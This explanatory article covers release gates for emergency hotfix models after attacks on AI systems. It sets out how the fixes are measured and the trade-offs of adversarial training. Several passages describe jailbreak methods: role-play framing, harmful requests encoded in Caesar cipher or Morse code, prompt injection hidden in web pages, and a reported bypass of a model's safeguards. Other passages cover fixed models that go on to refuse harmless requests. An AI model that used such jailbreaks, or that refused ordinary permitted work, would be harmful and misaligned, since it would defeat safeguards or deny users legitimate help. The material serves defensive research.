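# Validating an emergency hotfix model: stopping the attacks behind an incident without losing ordinary accuracy

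## What is a hotfix model, and what does its release gate check?

In ordinary software, a hotfix is a small change released outside the normal schedule because a fault is already doing damage. Machine-learning systems need hotfixes too, because attackers look for inputs that make them give the wrong answer. An attacker may alter the pixels of a banned picture until an image filter lets it through, or word a request so that a chatbot provides something its makers trained it to refuse (a jailbreak). When such an attack works on a running system, the operator usually can't wait for the next planned version, so it changes the model, or a classifier or filter that guards the model, and ships the change quickly. The changed system is a hotfix model, and the release gate is the set of tests that a candidate must pass before it replaces the running system.

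Machine learning needs a gate more than most software does, because retraining a model can change its answers to inputs that nobody meant to affect. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe how the network company Cisco updates its guards for language models and warn that a new version may block inputs that the old one allowed, disrupting a customer's work. Testing for this is still new. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations for Microsoft and, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, listed patching attacked models among the gaps that still needed research.

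### From incident to release

A recent case shows the usual order of events. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt it that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government learned of the researchers' report and put export controls on the model on June 12, and the company suspended access for everyone. Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new guard classifier, a smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. In testing, it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access on July 1. The company wrote that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but published no figure for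 the increase.

Most fixes get less attention than that one. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the guard classifier of Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, through six such rounds. Staff confirm that a new kind of attack is getting through and collect at least 30 examples of it. Language models then write about 4,000 training samples in the same style, half harmful and half harmless, and an automated process keeps the ones most useful for training. The guard trains on these and on samples kept from earlier rounds to produce the candidate. The candidate's test scores determine whether it goes live, gets further training, or goes back to the start with fresh data. Between April and June 2026, Sangfor put 15 new threats through this process, and 14 ended in a release. The other was an attack written in a language with little training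 data. The process failed on it twice, and it went to human engineers.

### The forms a hotfix takes

Operators have four main things they can change, and they often change more than one at once.

- Retrained weights: the operator trains the model itself on the attack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) announced a fix of this kind for a browser agent, after an automated attacker inside the company had found a new class of prompt injection (instructions hidden in a web page or email, which the agent reads and obeys).
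- A retrained guard classifier: the main model stays as it was and only its guard changes, as with Fable 5 and at Sangfor.
- A filter rule: a written pattern that blocks any text matching it. At Cisco, rules go out first as a stopgap, since releasing a retrained model safely takes days to weeks.
- A changed system prompt: the operator rewrites the standing instructions that a language model receives before each conversation. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* describes how xAI took its chatbot offline and removed an outdated instruction that it blamed for extremist posts.

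The Grok fix responded to a bad update, but an operator would use the same remedy after an attack. Some fixes fall between these forms. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes a patch that puts a short learned prefix in front of a model's inputs. The prefix works somewhat like a system prompt, except that training sets its content. It adds only 0.003% to LLaMA-2's parameter count.

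### What the gate measures

The baseline is the system that was running when the incident happened. The operator runs the same tests on it and the hotfix, because a hotfix score of 93% on ordinary inputs is hard to interpret without knowing whether the old system scored 93% or 99%.

The incident set holds the recorded inputs that caused the incident, each with the answer the system should have given. Incident accuracy is the share of this set that the candidate handles correctly. The baseline should score at or near zero, because the set contains only inputs it failed on. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of 400 jailbreaks for testing repairs to language models, counts a harmful prompt only if the model under repair has answered it. The baseline is still worth rerunning, because many language models choose their words partly at random and may refuse a prompt they answered before.

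The clean set is a labelled sample of ordinary inputs that nobody has manipulated, and clean accuracy is the share of it that a system handles correctly. For an image or text classifier, that means giving the right label. A language model's task rarely has one right answer, so clean accuracy splits into two measurements. One is the model's score on ordinary tasks, such as writing code or answering questions. The other is the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system blocks, refuses or sends to a weaker model. (Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8.) *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes guards built for Anthropic's Claude models, measured refusals on 5,000 random conversations from the company's own traffic.

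Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that still get the result the attacker wants. For a filter facing a fixed set of recorded attacks, it is 100% minus incident accuracy, so catching 95% of the attacks leaves a success rate of 5%. With language models, the success rate can be lower than the share of attacks the guard misses, because an attack may get past the guard and produce nothing useful. Anthropic reports that in a very small fraction of cases the Amazon technique can still draw some information out of Fable 5, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Whoever builds the incident set has to decide in advance how to score such answers.

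Averages also hide something. A hotfix can get as many clean inputs right as the baseline did and still fail on different ones. A newly broken input is one that the baseline handled correctly and the hotfix gets wrong; papers call it a negative flip or a regression fault. You, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches*, give it a formula. If *M* is the old model, *M′* the fixed one, and *y* the right answer for an input *x*, they measure

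P( *M′*(*x*) ≠ *y* | *M*(*x*) = *y* ),

the probability that the fixed model is wrong on an input, given that the old one was right. They keep this apart from the definition of fixing itself, which only requires a changed model that tries to get a given list of mistakes right. Nothing in that definition protects the inputs that already worked. In their tests of 16 fixing methods, no method gave the best repair while also improving accuracy and preserving the other properties they measured. (Why a fix for one thing damages another is a question about how models learn.)

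### Two conditions joined by AND

The basic gate releases a candidate only if both of these hold:

incident accuracy of the hotfix ≥ floor

AND

clean accuracy of the hotfix ≥ clean accuracy of the baseline − margin.

The floor is the lowest incident accuracy the operator will accept. The margin is the largest drop in clean accuracy from the baseline that the operator will accept. For a language model, the operator sets two margins, one for the drop in task scores and one for the rise in the false refusal rate. How large each margin should be depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

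Four candidates show what each condition does.

| Candidate | Incident accuracy at or above the floor? | Clean accuracy within the margin? | Useful as a fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline, unchanged | No | Yes | No |
| A model that blocks everything | Yes | No | No |
| A model that memorises the incident inputs | Yes | Yes | No |
| A sound fix | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most guards give each input a harm score and block anything above a threshold, so an operator can always stop more attacks by lowering the threshold, but this can also block more harmless requests. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) measured how many harmless requests a guard would block if its threshold were low enough to catch every known attack. One guard had missed only 1 of 321 recorded attacks, but it had given that attack such a low harm score that a threshold low enough to catch it would also have blocked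 every harmless request in the comparison set. Sangfor's guard had a milder version of this problem before its fixes began. On inputs framed as role-play, it caught 97% of the harmful ones but also flagged 67% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score on that test, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into a single figure from 0 to 100, was still 84, which is a good reason to look at the two kinds of error separately.

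Research on ordinary software gives a rough idea of how much an operator misses by checking only whether a fix stops the attack. *DeepDiff* (2026) tested ways of catching faulty security patches. A method that never compared the old program with the new one caught 6% of the incorrect patches. Running both programs on harmless inputs and looking for differences caught 64%, but it also flagged 18% of the correct patches. Developers intend some changes in behaviour, so a release gate for models will also raise some false alarms.

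The memorising model is harder to deal with because it passes the gate. For example, an operator could respond to an attack on an image filter by storing a digital fingerprint of every picture in the incident set and blocking exact matches. Incident accuracy would be 100% and clean accuracy wouldn't change. But if the attacker then changed one pixel, the fingerprint would no longer match and the picture would get through. A learned model can fail in much the same way without anyone having planned it.

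A gate therefore also needs to test the candidate on attacks it has not seen. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) compared five quick fixes this way. It measured the attack success rate on new attacks of the kind each fix had learned from, then on an altered version of each attack, and it measured how often the fixed system refused harmless queries. In one of the attacks, the harmful request is written in code. The fixes learned from requests in a Caesar cipher (each letter shifted along the alphabet) or in ASCII number codes, and were then tested on requests in Morse code. *PatchBench* similarly tests prompts close to the original failure, including paraphrased, reformatted and translated versions, alongside harmless prompts that look like the harmful one.

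Companies' own gates follow this pattern only in part. According to Ming and colleagues, Sangfor releases a candidate if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 and its score on no earlier threat has dropped by more than 5 points. The test excludes the examples that started the round, so a candidate can't pass by memorising them. The limit on drops protects earlier fixes but not ordinary performance. Sangfor tracks general performance on six public benchmarks, but the rule doesn't include those scores, so the rule alone would not stop a candidate that did badly on them. After six rounds, though, none of the six scores was more than a quarter of a point below where it began.

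Cisco's gate is closer to the basic one. Swanda and colleagues compare the new version with the running one on recall (the share of attacks it catches), false positive rate (the share of harmless inputs it flags), and the share of all inputs it flags. The last measure can be computed without labels, but it can rise whether or not the extra flags are correct.

The same two measurements also work for a fix meant to make a classifier block less. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining the classifier to block fewer harmless biology questions, then checking that it would still generally trigger on harmful content.

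### An invented example: the upload filter

A hypothetical image-sharing site's filter receives 1,000,000 uploads a day. Of these, 100 are attacks, and all 100 succeed. The site's engineers collect an incident set of 200 attack images, 50 from each of four attack families. An attack family is a group of attacks that share one technique and differ only in details such as target or settings. The baseline missed all 200 images, so its incident accuracy is 0%.

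The engineers build a hotfix that gets 190 of the 200 right, an incident accuracy of 95%. On a clean set of 10,000 ordinary uploads, the baseline gets 94.0% right and the hotfix gets 93.6%.

| Clean set of 10,000 | Hotfix right | Hotfix wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 9,280 | 120 | 9,400 |
| Baseline wrong | 80 | 520 | 600 |
| Total | 9,360 | 640 | 10,000 |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, or a net 40 images. The hotfix broke 120 images that the baseline had handled correctly and repaired 80 that it had not, so it changed the outcome for 200 images. The formula from You and colleagues divides the 120 broken images by the 9,400 that the baseline had handled correctly, which gives about 1.3%.

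The hotfix passes the basic gate if the site set its floor at 95% or lower and its margin at 0.4 points or more. With a margin of 0.3 points, it fails, and the site keeps running the baseline, which lets all the attacks through, while the engineers try again.

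## Why can a fix for an attack make the model worse on ordinary inputs?

The upload filter's hotfix misclassified 120 ordinary images that the baseline had classified correctly. A model uses the same weights for every input, so a change that alters its answer to an attack can also alter its answers to ordinary inputs. This damage has three common causes. The fix may move the boundary between allowed and blocked inputs so far that the model blocks harmless ones. It may stop the model from using clues that are usually reliable but that an attacker can fake. Or the new training may weaken abilities that the incident inputs don't require.

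### A moved decision boundary

A guard classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs whose harm score equals its threshold. An attack that gets through lies on the allowed side, so the fix has to move the boundary past it. The guard then also blocks every harmless input between the old boundary and the new one.

Suppose the image-sharing site's filter blocks images that score above 0.80, and the 200 attack images scored between 0.62 and 0.79. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would catch all of them. But if 30 of the 10,000 ordinary uploads in the clean set also scored between 0.60 and 0.80, the filter would now block those. Out of a million daily uploads, the site would block about 3,000 harmless images a day to stop 100 attacks.

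Retraining can be more precise, because it can raise the scores of the attack images and leave most others alone. But a small set of attacks rarely shows which of their features matter. If every recorded jailbreak is a role-play and few of the harmless training examples are, a guard can fit the data well by treating role-play as a sign of harm. The usual remedy is to add harmless examples that resemble the attacks, as Sangfor does when it makes half of its new training samples harmless. Some ordinary inputs will still closely resemble the attacks. For example, a request to find a bug in a program may come from its developer or from someone who wants to break into it. The new classifier for Fable 5 flags more harmless requests in this kind of work.

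Training a language model itself can have the same effect. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, trained three models to mention a hazard when a question touches on one, such as the choking risk of whole cherry tomatoes for a toddler. They then tested the models on harmless questions about related subjects, such as which snacks suit a 12-month-old. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, because it had begun to refuse harmless questions connected with a few of the hazards. The other two models scored at least as well as before, so this kind of damage isn't inevitable.

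### Adversarial training

An operator could try to fit the boundary tightly around the recorded attacks and leave everything else where it was. But the attacker can then change the attack slightly and get past again. Adversarial training deals with this by training the model on the most damaging small changes to each input. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write its goal as

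min over θ of E[ max over δ in Δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*; θ) ].

θ stands for the model's weights, *x* for an input and *y* for its correct label. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over inputs. Δ is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as altering every pixel by no more than a small fixed amount. The inner part finds the change δ that raises the current model's loss the most. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered input. Training alternates between the two, so the model is always trained on attacks that work against its latest version.

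Tsipras and colleagues built a simple classification task to show why this can reduce ordinary accuracy. Each label is +1 or −1, with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small.

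With *d* = 10,000 and η = 3/√*d* = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the right sign more than 99% of the time, because its standard deviation is 1/√*d*, or 0.01, which puts its mean three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A model trained for ordinary accuracy will therefore rely on the average, since the strong feature alone would give it only 95% accuracy.

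An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, which is 0.06, has little effect on the strong feature, whose value is either +1 or −1. But the attack can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side, and their average then gives the wrong label more than 99% of the time. Adversarial training produces a model that relies on the strong feature and scores 95% with or without the attack. Its clean accuracy is more than four points lower than before. The new mistakes are on ordinary inputs where the strong feature is wrong but the weak features would have given the right answer.

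A compromise between the two models doesn't escape the problem. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a model's error rate on clean inputs is at most *e*, its accuracy under this attack is at most

*p* / (1 − *p*) × *e*,

where *p* is the reliability of the strong feature. With *p* = 0.95, the limit is 19*e*. A count of 1,000 inputs shows where it comes from:

- The strong feature is wrong on about 50 of the 1,000. A model with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 10 mistakes, so on at least 40 of those 50 it must side with the weak features.
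- The attacker reverses the weak features on the other 950 inputs. To the model, these now look just like the cases where the two kinds of feature disagree, so it again sides with the weak ones at least 80% of the time. This time they are wrong, and it gets at most 190 of the 950 right.
- On the remaining 50, the attack makes both kinds of feature point to the wrong label. If all 10 of the model's clean mistakes were among the disagreements, it gets all 50 wrong.

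That leaves 190 correct answers out of 1,000, or 19%. By the same reasoning, a model with 96% clean accuracy could reach 76% under attack.

More data would not help here, because the proof assumes complete knowledge of how inputs and labels relate. On real images, though, the effect of adversarial training depended on the amount of data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on only a few examples, it raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. On full datasets it lowered clean accuracy, and the drop grew with the strength of the attack. Mixing unaltered images into the training didn't eliminate the drop.

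A fix can greatly reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, known as clean accuracy. *DeepPatch* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reproduces earlier results in which clean accuracy fell from over 90% to around 75% as the attacks used in training got stronger. In the paper's own tests on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, every competing method that classified more than 45% of altered images correctly lost over 15 points of clean accuracy.

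Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, link this cost to the position of the decision boundary. They call the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets wrong its natural error. Robust error is the share that it gets wrong when an attacker may move each input by a distance of up to ε. An input counts towards robust error either because the model already had it wrong, or because the model had it right but the boundary lies close enough for the attacker to push the input across. The share of inputs in the latter position is the boundary error, so

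robust error = natural error + boundary error.

A fix can reduce the boundary error by moving the boundary away from the data. If there is no empty space to move it into, the boundary will cross other inputs and natural error will rise. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1 and the correct label switches at every step of length ε. A perfect classifier has a natural error of 0%, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has no boundary. It gets half the inputs wrong with or without an attack, so its robust error is 50%. Judged by robust error alone, the classifier that ignores its input is better, just as a filter that blocks every upload would get a perfect score on the incident set.

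Their training method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term:

minimise E[ φ( *f*(*X*)*Y* ) + max φ( *f*(*X*)*f*(*X′*) / λ ) ].

The model's score *f*(*X*) is positive for one class and negative for the other, and *Y* is the correct label, +1 or −1. The function φ is a loss that shrinks as its input grows, so the first term is small when the model is confidently right about the original input. The second term penalises how much the model's answer can change when the original is replaced by an altered version *X′* within ε of it. λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example of the line, a very large λ leads to the perfect but fragile classifier, and a λ near zero leads to the one that labels every input positive. An operator who fine-tunes a hotfix this way can train several versions with different values of λ and see which pass the gate.

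In 2019, a model trained with TRADES correctly classified about 57% of images under attack by someone who knew its weights, compared with at most about 47% for earlier defences. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to attack. Both papers' figures are now out of date, and the 2018 study compared different models, so it can't show what happens to a single model when someone repairs it.

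### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't inherent. It proves that if the classes are some distance apart, a classifier whose output changes smoothly with its input can be both accurate and robust.

A classifier can resist an attack without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs if the classes are far enough apart. For example, unaltered images from different classes might always be at least 2*r* apart, while the attacker can move an image by less than *r*. A rule that gives each image the label of the nearest possible unaltered image would then make no mistakes on altered or unaltered images. An altered image is still less than *r* from its original and more than *r* from every unaltered image in any other class, so it keeps the right label.

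Neither of the two constructed examples meets this condition. On Zhang and colleagues' line, the classes touch wherever the label switches. In the task with strong and weak features, the same input can occur with either label, so there is no gap between the classes. The disagreement is partly about whether real data look more like these examples or like well-separated classes, and the answer may differ by application. Photographs of cats and lorries are easy to tell apart, but two requests to a language model can differ by one word and need opposite decisions from its guard.

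The proof shows that a good classifier exists but does not provide a way to train one, because the nearest-image rule requires every possible image, which nobody has. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even where an accurate and robust classifier exists, current models may get their accuracy from fragile features, which robust training will then remove. Still, the existence proof gives an operator a reason to try other training methods before accepting a fix that lowers clean accuracy.

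*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a method that adds unlabelled inputs to the training data and uses a normally trained model's predictions as their labels. The new model learns to match those predictions on unaltered inputs and to keep its answers steady when an attacker alters them. This would suit a hotfix, since the baseline model can label recent traffic with little effort. But if that traffic contains the attack, the baseline will label it harmless and the new model will learn the mistake that the hotfix is supposed to correct. The engineers would first need to remove anything that resembles the incident.

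### Forgetting

A fix can also make the model worse on inputs that are nothing like the attack. Neural networks don't store each ability in its own set of weights, so the weights that help a language model refuse a jailbreak may also help it solve equations. If engineers fine-tune on the incident set alone, each training step changes the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on those inputs, even if this makes the model worse on others.

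For one small step of size *s*, the change in loss on ordinary inputs is approximately

−*s* × (*g*_ordinary · *g*_incident),

where each *g* is a gradient, the direction in which the loss on that group of inputs rises fastest. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their product is positive and the step helps ordinary inputs too. If they point in opposing directions, the step makes ordinary performance worse. Hundreds of steps on the same few examples can add up to a large loss. When the training also includes ordinary examples, their gradient becomes part of each step and counteracts changes that would harm them. Sangfor's practice of retraining on samples from earlier rounds works in this way.

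Han and colleagues give an example of what can happen when a fix is trained without ordinary data. They took 100 harmful requests that the models usually refuse when asked plainly, and paired each with a version disguised by a jailbreak. They recorded each model's answers to the plain versions, then fine-tuned it to give the same answers to the disguised ones. The training set they describe contains no ordinary requests.

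On gpt-oss-20b, an openly available model from OpenAI, the fix cut the success rate of jailbreaks not seen in training from 36.2% to zero, so the model would have passed a release test that covered only attacks. But its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 90.6% to 6.8%, and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%.

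The model's 3.5% score on GPQA suggests that it mostly failed to give a usable answer, since the questions have four options and random guessing would score about 25%. It probably didn't simply forget its mathematics and science. Han and colleagues report that this version refused harmless requests much more often, which is easy to learn from a training set made up almost entirely of refusals. They didn't count refusals and wrong answers separately on these tests, so it isn't clear how much ability the model lost and how much it kept but stopped using.

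The same procedure lowered other models' scores on different tests. Qwen3-4B lost less than two points on the mathematics problems but fell from 84.3% to 45.3% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. The larger Qwen3-8B lost only seven points on IFEval but 40 on the science questions. An operator who had tested Qwen3-4B on mathematics alone would have missed most of the damage.

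### Sixteen repair methods compared

The most systematic evidence on side effects comes from studying repairs for ordinary mistakes, not for attacks. You et al. applied 16 published repair methods to five image classifiers with 8 to 249 layers.

| Dataset | Contents | Model | Accuracy before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | LeNet5 | 97.90% |
| UTKFace | Faces | FaceNet | 90.33% |
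| CIFAR10 | Objects, 10 classes | VGG16 | 86.22% |
| CIFAR10S | CIFAR10 with some images in grey | ResNet18 | 65.54% |
| ImageNet | Objects, 1,000 classes | DenseNet121 | 71.70% |

The researchers took any extra examples a method needed from a repair set. They chose the best version of each repaired model on a validation set and computed the final scores on a separate test set. They ran everything three times.

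Six of the methods change the whole model, usually by retraining or fine-tuning it on selected or additional data. Two change particular layers, using constraint solving or formal verification to find a small edit that corrects the mistakes. The other eight adjust only the individual neurons or weights that seem responsible for the mistakes.

| Level of repair | Errors fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Newly broken inputs |
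|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

The errors in this table are test images that the baseline got wrong. These images were not used in training, so the figures measure how well a repair worked on new images, which is a harder test than incident accuracy. The table reports newly broken inputs as a share of the whole test set.

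Only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset fixed more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 used methods that work on the whole model. Neuron-level methods, which change only a few neurons, lost the most accuracy on average. You et al. suggest that neurons work in combination, so adjusting some on their own can disrupt the rest.

How much a method changed the model strongly affected both how many errors it fixed and how many it introduced. In one setting, Editable Training fixed about 36% of the errors but caused new ones on about 12% of the test images. GenMuNN caused no new errors, but it also fixed none on four of the five datasets. I-REPAIR is meant for engineers who have few examples and no access to the original training data, as can easily happen in an emergency. It severely lowered accuracy on four datasets and caused new errors on an average of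 4.05% of inputs.

Repairs also got harder as models got bigger. Apricot, which compares the model with versions trained on parts of the data, fixed over 70% of the errors on MNIST and slightly improved accuracy. On CIFAR10S it fixed 2.62% of the errors, and on ImageNet it reduced accuracy by more than 10%, which the researchers counted as a failure. It also took more than 227 hours on CIFAR10.

The study by You and colleagues also measured robustness, by attacking each repaired model with small changes to the images. HUDD, which retrains on typical examples of a model's failures, was among the best methods for raising accuracy, but it left the models easier to attack. The researchers suspect that it had overfitted to a small number of failures. Apricot and Editable Training, by contrast, cut the attack success rate on MNIST by roughly 70% and 80% from its level before repair. One of the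 layer methods also reduced fairness, increasing the measured difference in treatment between racial groups on UTKFace by 44%.

The classifiers in the study are small by present standards, and their mistakes were not caused by an attacker. An attack may be easier to repair than scattered ordinary errors, because its inputs share a technique. Still, the study's results are a reason not to assume that a repair is harmless just because it is small or leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

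### Methods built to limit the damage

One option is to keep the old model and let both versions vote. In soft voting, for example, the system averages the confidence that the old and repaired models give to each label. You et al. tried five ways of combining the versions and report that these reduced the side effects while keeping accuracy fairly high. However, the old model let the attack through, and its vote may do so again, so the operator has to rerun the incident set on the combined system.

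Another option is to combine the weights. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, fine-tune a model on the task that needs fixing and then choose a point between the old weights and the new ones:

θ_patched = (1 − α) × θ_old + α × θ_new.

If a weight was 0.20 before fine-tuning and 0.60 after it, an α of 0.25 moves the weight a quarter of the way, to 0.30. Setting α to 0 restores the old model, and setting it to 1 keeps the whole change. Mixing the weights takes no further training, so an operator can quickly produce several candidates and test each one. The operator should choose among them using data that is not in the final test, because the best score among many candidates will be partly due to luck.

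Ilharco and colleagues tried this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions. Accuracy rose by 15 to 60 percentage points on nine tasks that CLIP had done badly, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed within one point of the original. The method also worked better on larger models, the opposite of what You and colleagues found. However, the nine tasks reflected gaps in CLIP's abilities, and no one was trying to get round the patch.

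DeepPatch applies to convolutional networks, image models that pass a picture through layers of filters, each of which responds to a particular pattern. It trains replacements for some filters on altered images and keeps the originals alongside them. When a new image arrives, one component measures whether it looks more like the clean images or the altered ones that engineers used to calibrate the system. That component then switches on the original or replacement filters in the later layers. If it correctly identifies an ordinary image as clean, the model processes that image as it did before the patch.

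Wei and colleagues tested the method on six models and four datasets and report that it kept the clean accuracy of all the original models while making them substantially more robust. In their tests on CIFAR10, competing methods lost over 15 points of clean accuracy. But both results depend on the component that sorts clean images from altered ones. If it misclassifies an ordinary image as altered, the image goes to the replacements, which may get it wrong. An attacker who knows about this component could also look for altered images that it misclassifies as clean.

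For language models, Han and colleagues propose on-policy consistency training, which changes how the model learns from the same 100 pairs of requests. In the fine-tuning that ruined gpt-oss-20b, the model had to copy answers recorded in advance. In the on-policy version, it writes its own answer to the disguised request at every step. A frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the plain request, then rates each token (a word or piece of a word) by how likely it would have been to write it. For token *y*_t, the difference is

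log π_new(*y*_t | earlier tokens, disguised request) − log π_old(*y*_t | earlier tokens, plain request),

where π is the probability that each version gives to the token. Training reduces this difference, so the model learns to answer the disguised request as the original would have answered the plain one. Since it practises on text that it already tends to write, its weights should have less reason to change elsewhere.

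Han and colleagues measured attack success by training a second language model separately against each version, then giving it 40 attempts at each of 83 new harmful requests.

| Model and version | Attack success | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 95% | 89.2% | 40.9% | 84.3% |
| Recorded answers | 16.9% | 87.6% | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| On-policy | 0.0% | 88.6% | 43.4% | 68.4% |
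| Qwen3-8B, before | 100% | 80.8% | 57.1% | 84.1% |
| Recorded answers | 12.0% | 57.4% | 16.7% | 76.9% |
| On-policy | 1.2% | 59.2% | 37.9% | 76.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, before | 94% | 90.6% | 62.6% | 74.1% |
| Recorded answers | 0.0% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 10.2% |
| On-policy | 0.0% | 88.4% | 57.6% | 62.1% |

On gpt-oss-20b, the on-policy version stopped every attack and lost only about two points on the mathematics problems, while the model trained on recorded answers lost 84. Some of that difference may come from the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. In the jailbreak experiments, it was ten times higher for training on recorded answers than for the on-policy method. The paper's comparison doesn't rule out that training on recorded answers at a lower learning rate would have done less harm.

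The on-policy method is also slower, which matters to an operator whose system is under attack. Training the three models took about 16 hours in total, compared with about 20 minutes for the recorded answers. The damage was also sometimes larger than the paper's title suggests. All three models lost between 8 and 16 points on instruction following. Qwen3-8B also lost more than 21 points on the mathematics problems and 19 on the science questions, so a gate with a margin of even 15 points on either test would have rejected it, although it stopped nearly 99% of the attacks.

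## What should count as ordinary performance?

A margin on clean accuracy limits how much worse a hotfix can be on average, but a small group of inputs can still lose far more. The upload filter's hotfix lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 93.6%, a net loss of 40 correct answers on the clean set of 10,000 images. Suppose that 1% of ordinary uploads are medical scans, so the clean set contains 100 scans and the baseline gets about 94 of them right. If the entire net loss were on scans, accuracy on them would fall from 94% to 54%, while accuracy on everything else stayed the same. With a million uploads a day, the site would mishandle about 4,000 more scans daily.

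The overall change in accuracy is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of the inputs times its own change. If nothing else changes, a group can therefore lose up to

margin / share of inputs

before the gate rejects the hotfix. With a margin of 0.4 points, that is 40 points for a group that makes up 1% of inputs. A group that makes up 0.4% could lose every correct answer it had.

Improvements on other images can hide an even larger loss on scans. The hotfix introduced errors on 120 images and corrected errors on 80. All 94 scans that the baseline got right could be among those 120, with all 80 corrections on other images. The filter would then get every scan wrong and still score 93.6%.

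### Newly broken inputs

Newly broken inputs are those that the baseline got right and the hotfix gets wrong. Counting them separately keeps repairs from cancelling out new mistakes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure for image classifiers and divided the count by the total number of inputs. For the upload filter, that gives 120 out of 10,000, or 1.2%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of inputs that the old model got right, as You and colleagues do, which gives about 1.3%.

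The choice of denominator matters more when the old model is often wrong. In one of Sheng and Lu's tests, an update broke 365 of 3,000 answers, which is 12.2% of all questions but 29.3% of the 1,245 that the old model had answered correctly. An operator who sets a limit on newly broken inputs needs to specify which rate it applies to.

Yan and colleagues found that replacing a model can introduce many new mistakes even when average accuracy doesn't fall. They compared two copies of the image classifier ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both scored 78.3%, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were new mistakes, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of images. Even replacing AlexNet, a much older and weaker classifier, with ResNet-152 introduced errors on about 3%.

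To judge whether a rate is high, they compare it with the rate that would result if the two models' mistakes were unrelated:

(1 − old error rate) × new error rate.

For the upload filter, this is 0.94 × 0.064, or about 6.0%. The actual rate is 1.2%, a fifth of that, so most of the hotfix's mistakes are ones the baseline also makes. In the paper, two separately trained copies of a small classifier reached 30% by the same measure. A hotfix that starts from the baseline's weights will probably break fewer inputs than one trained from scratch.

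Engineers can also train for this directly. Yan and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the old model's outputs, with extra weight on the training images that the old model got right:

penalty = [α + β × (1 if the old model was right, otherwise 0)] × distance between the two models' outputs.

This cut the share of newly broken images from 6.44% to 2.35% and hardly changed the new model's error rate (30.29% without the penalty and 30.47% with it). Giving those images more weight in ordinary training worked much less well, and on a second dataset it raised the share of newly broken images from 7.77% to 11.07%. For a hotfix, setting α to zero makes sense, because the penalty then doesn't apply to the incident inputs, which the baseline got wrong.

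An operator can't find newly broken inputs just by checking borderline cases. *ELODI* (2022), which trains image classifiers to avoid newly broken inputs, reports that these typically include mistakes the new model makes with high confidence.

### Updates to language models

Language models have the same problem. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, replaced the base model under several task-specific systems, retrained each system in the same way as before, and found that some previously correct answers became wrong. Tasks such as summarising have no single right answer, so for those they compare scores:

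*D*(*x*) = *S*(new answer, reference) − *S*(old answer, reference).

*S* measures how closely an answer matches a reference written in advance, for example by counting shared words. A negative *D* means the new answer is worse, even if only trivially, so the paper also reports the average size of the drop.

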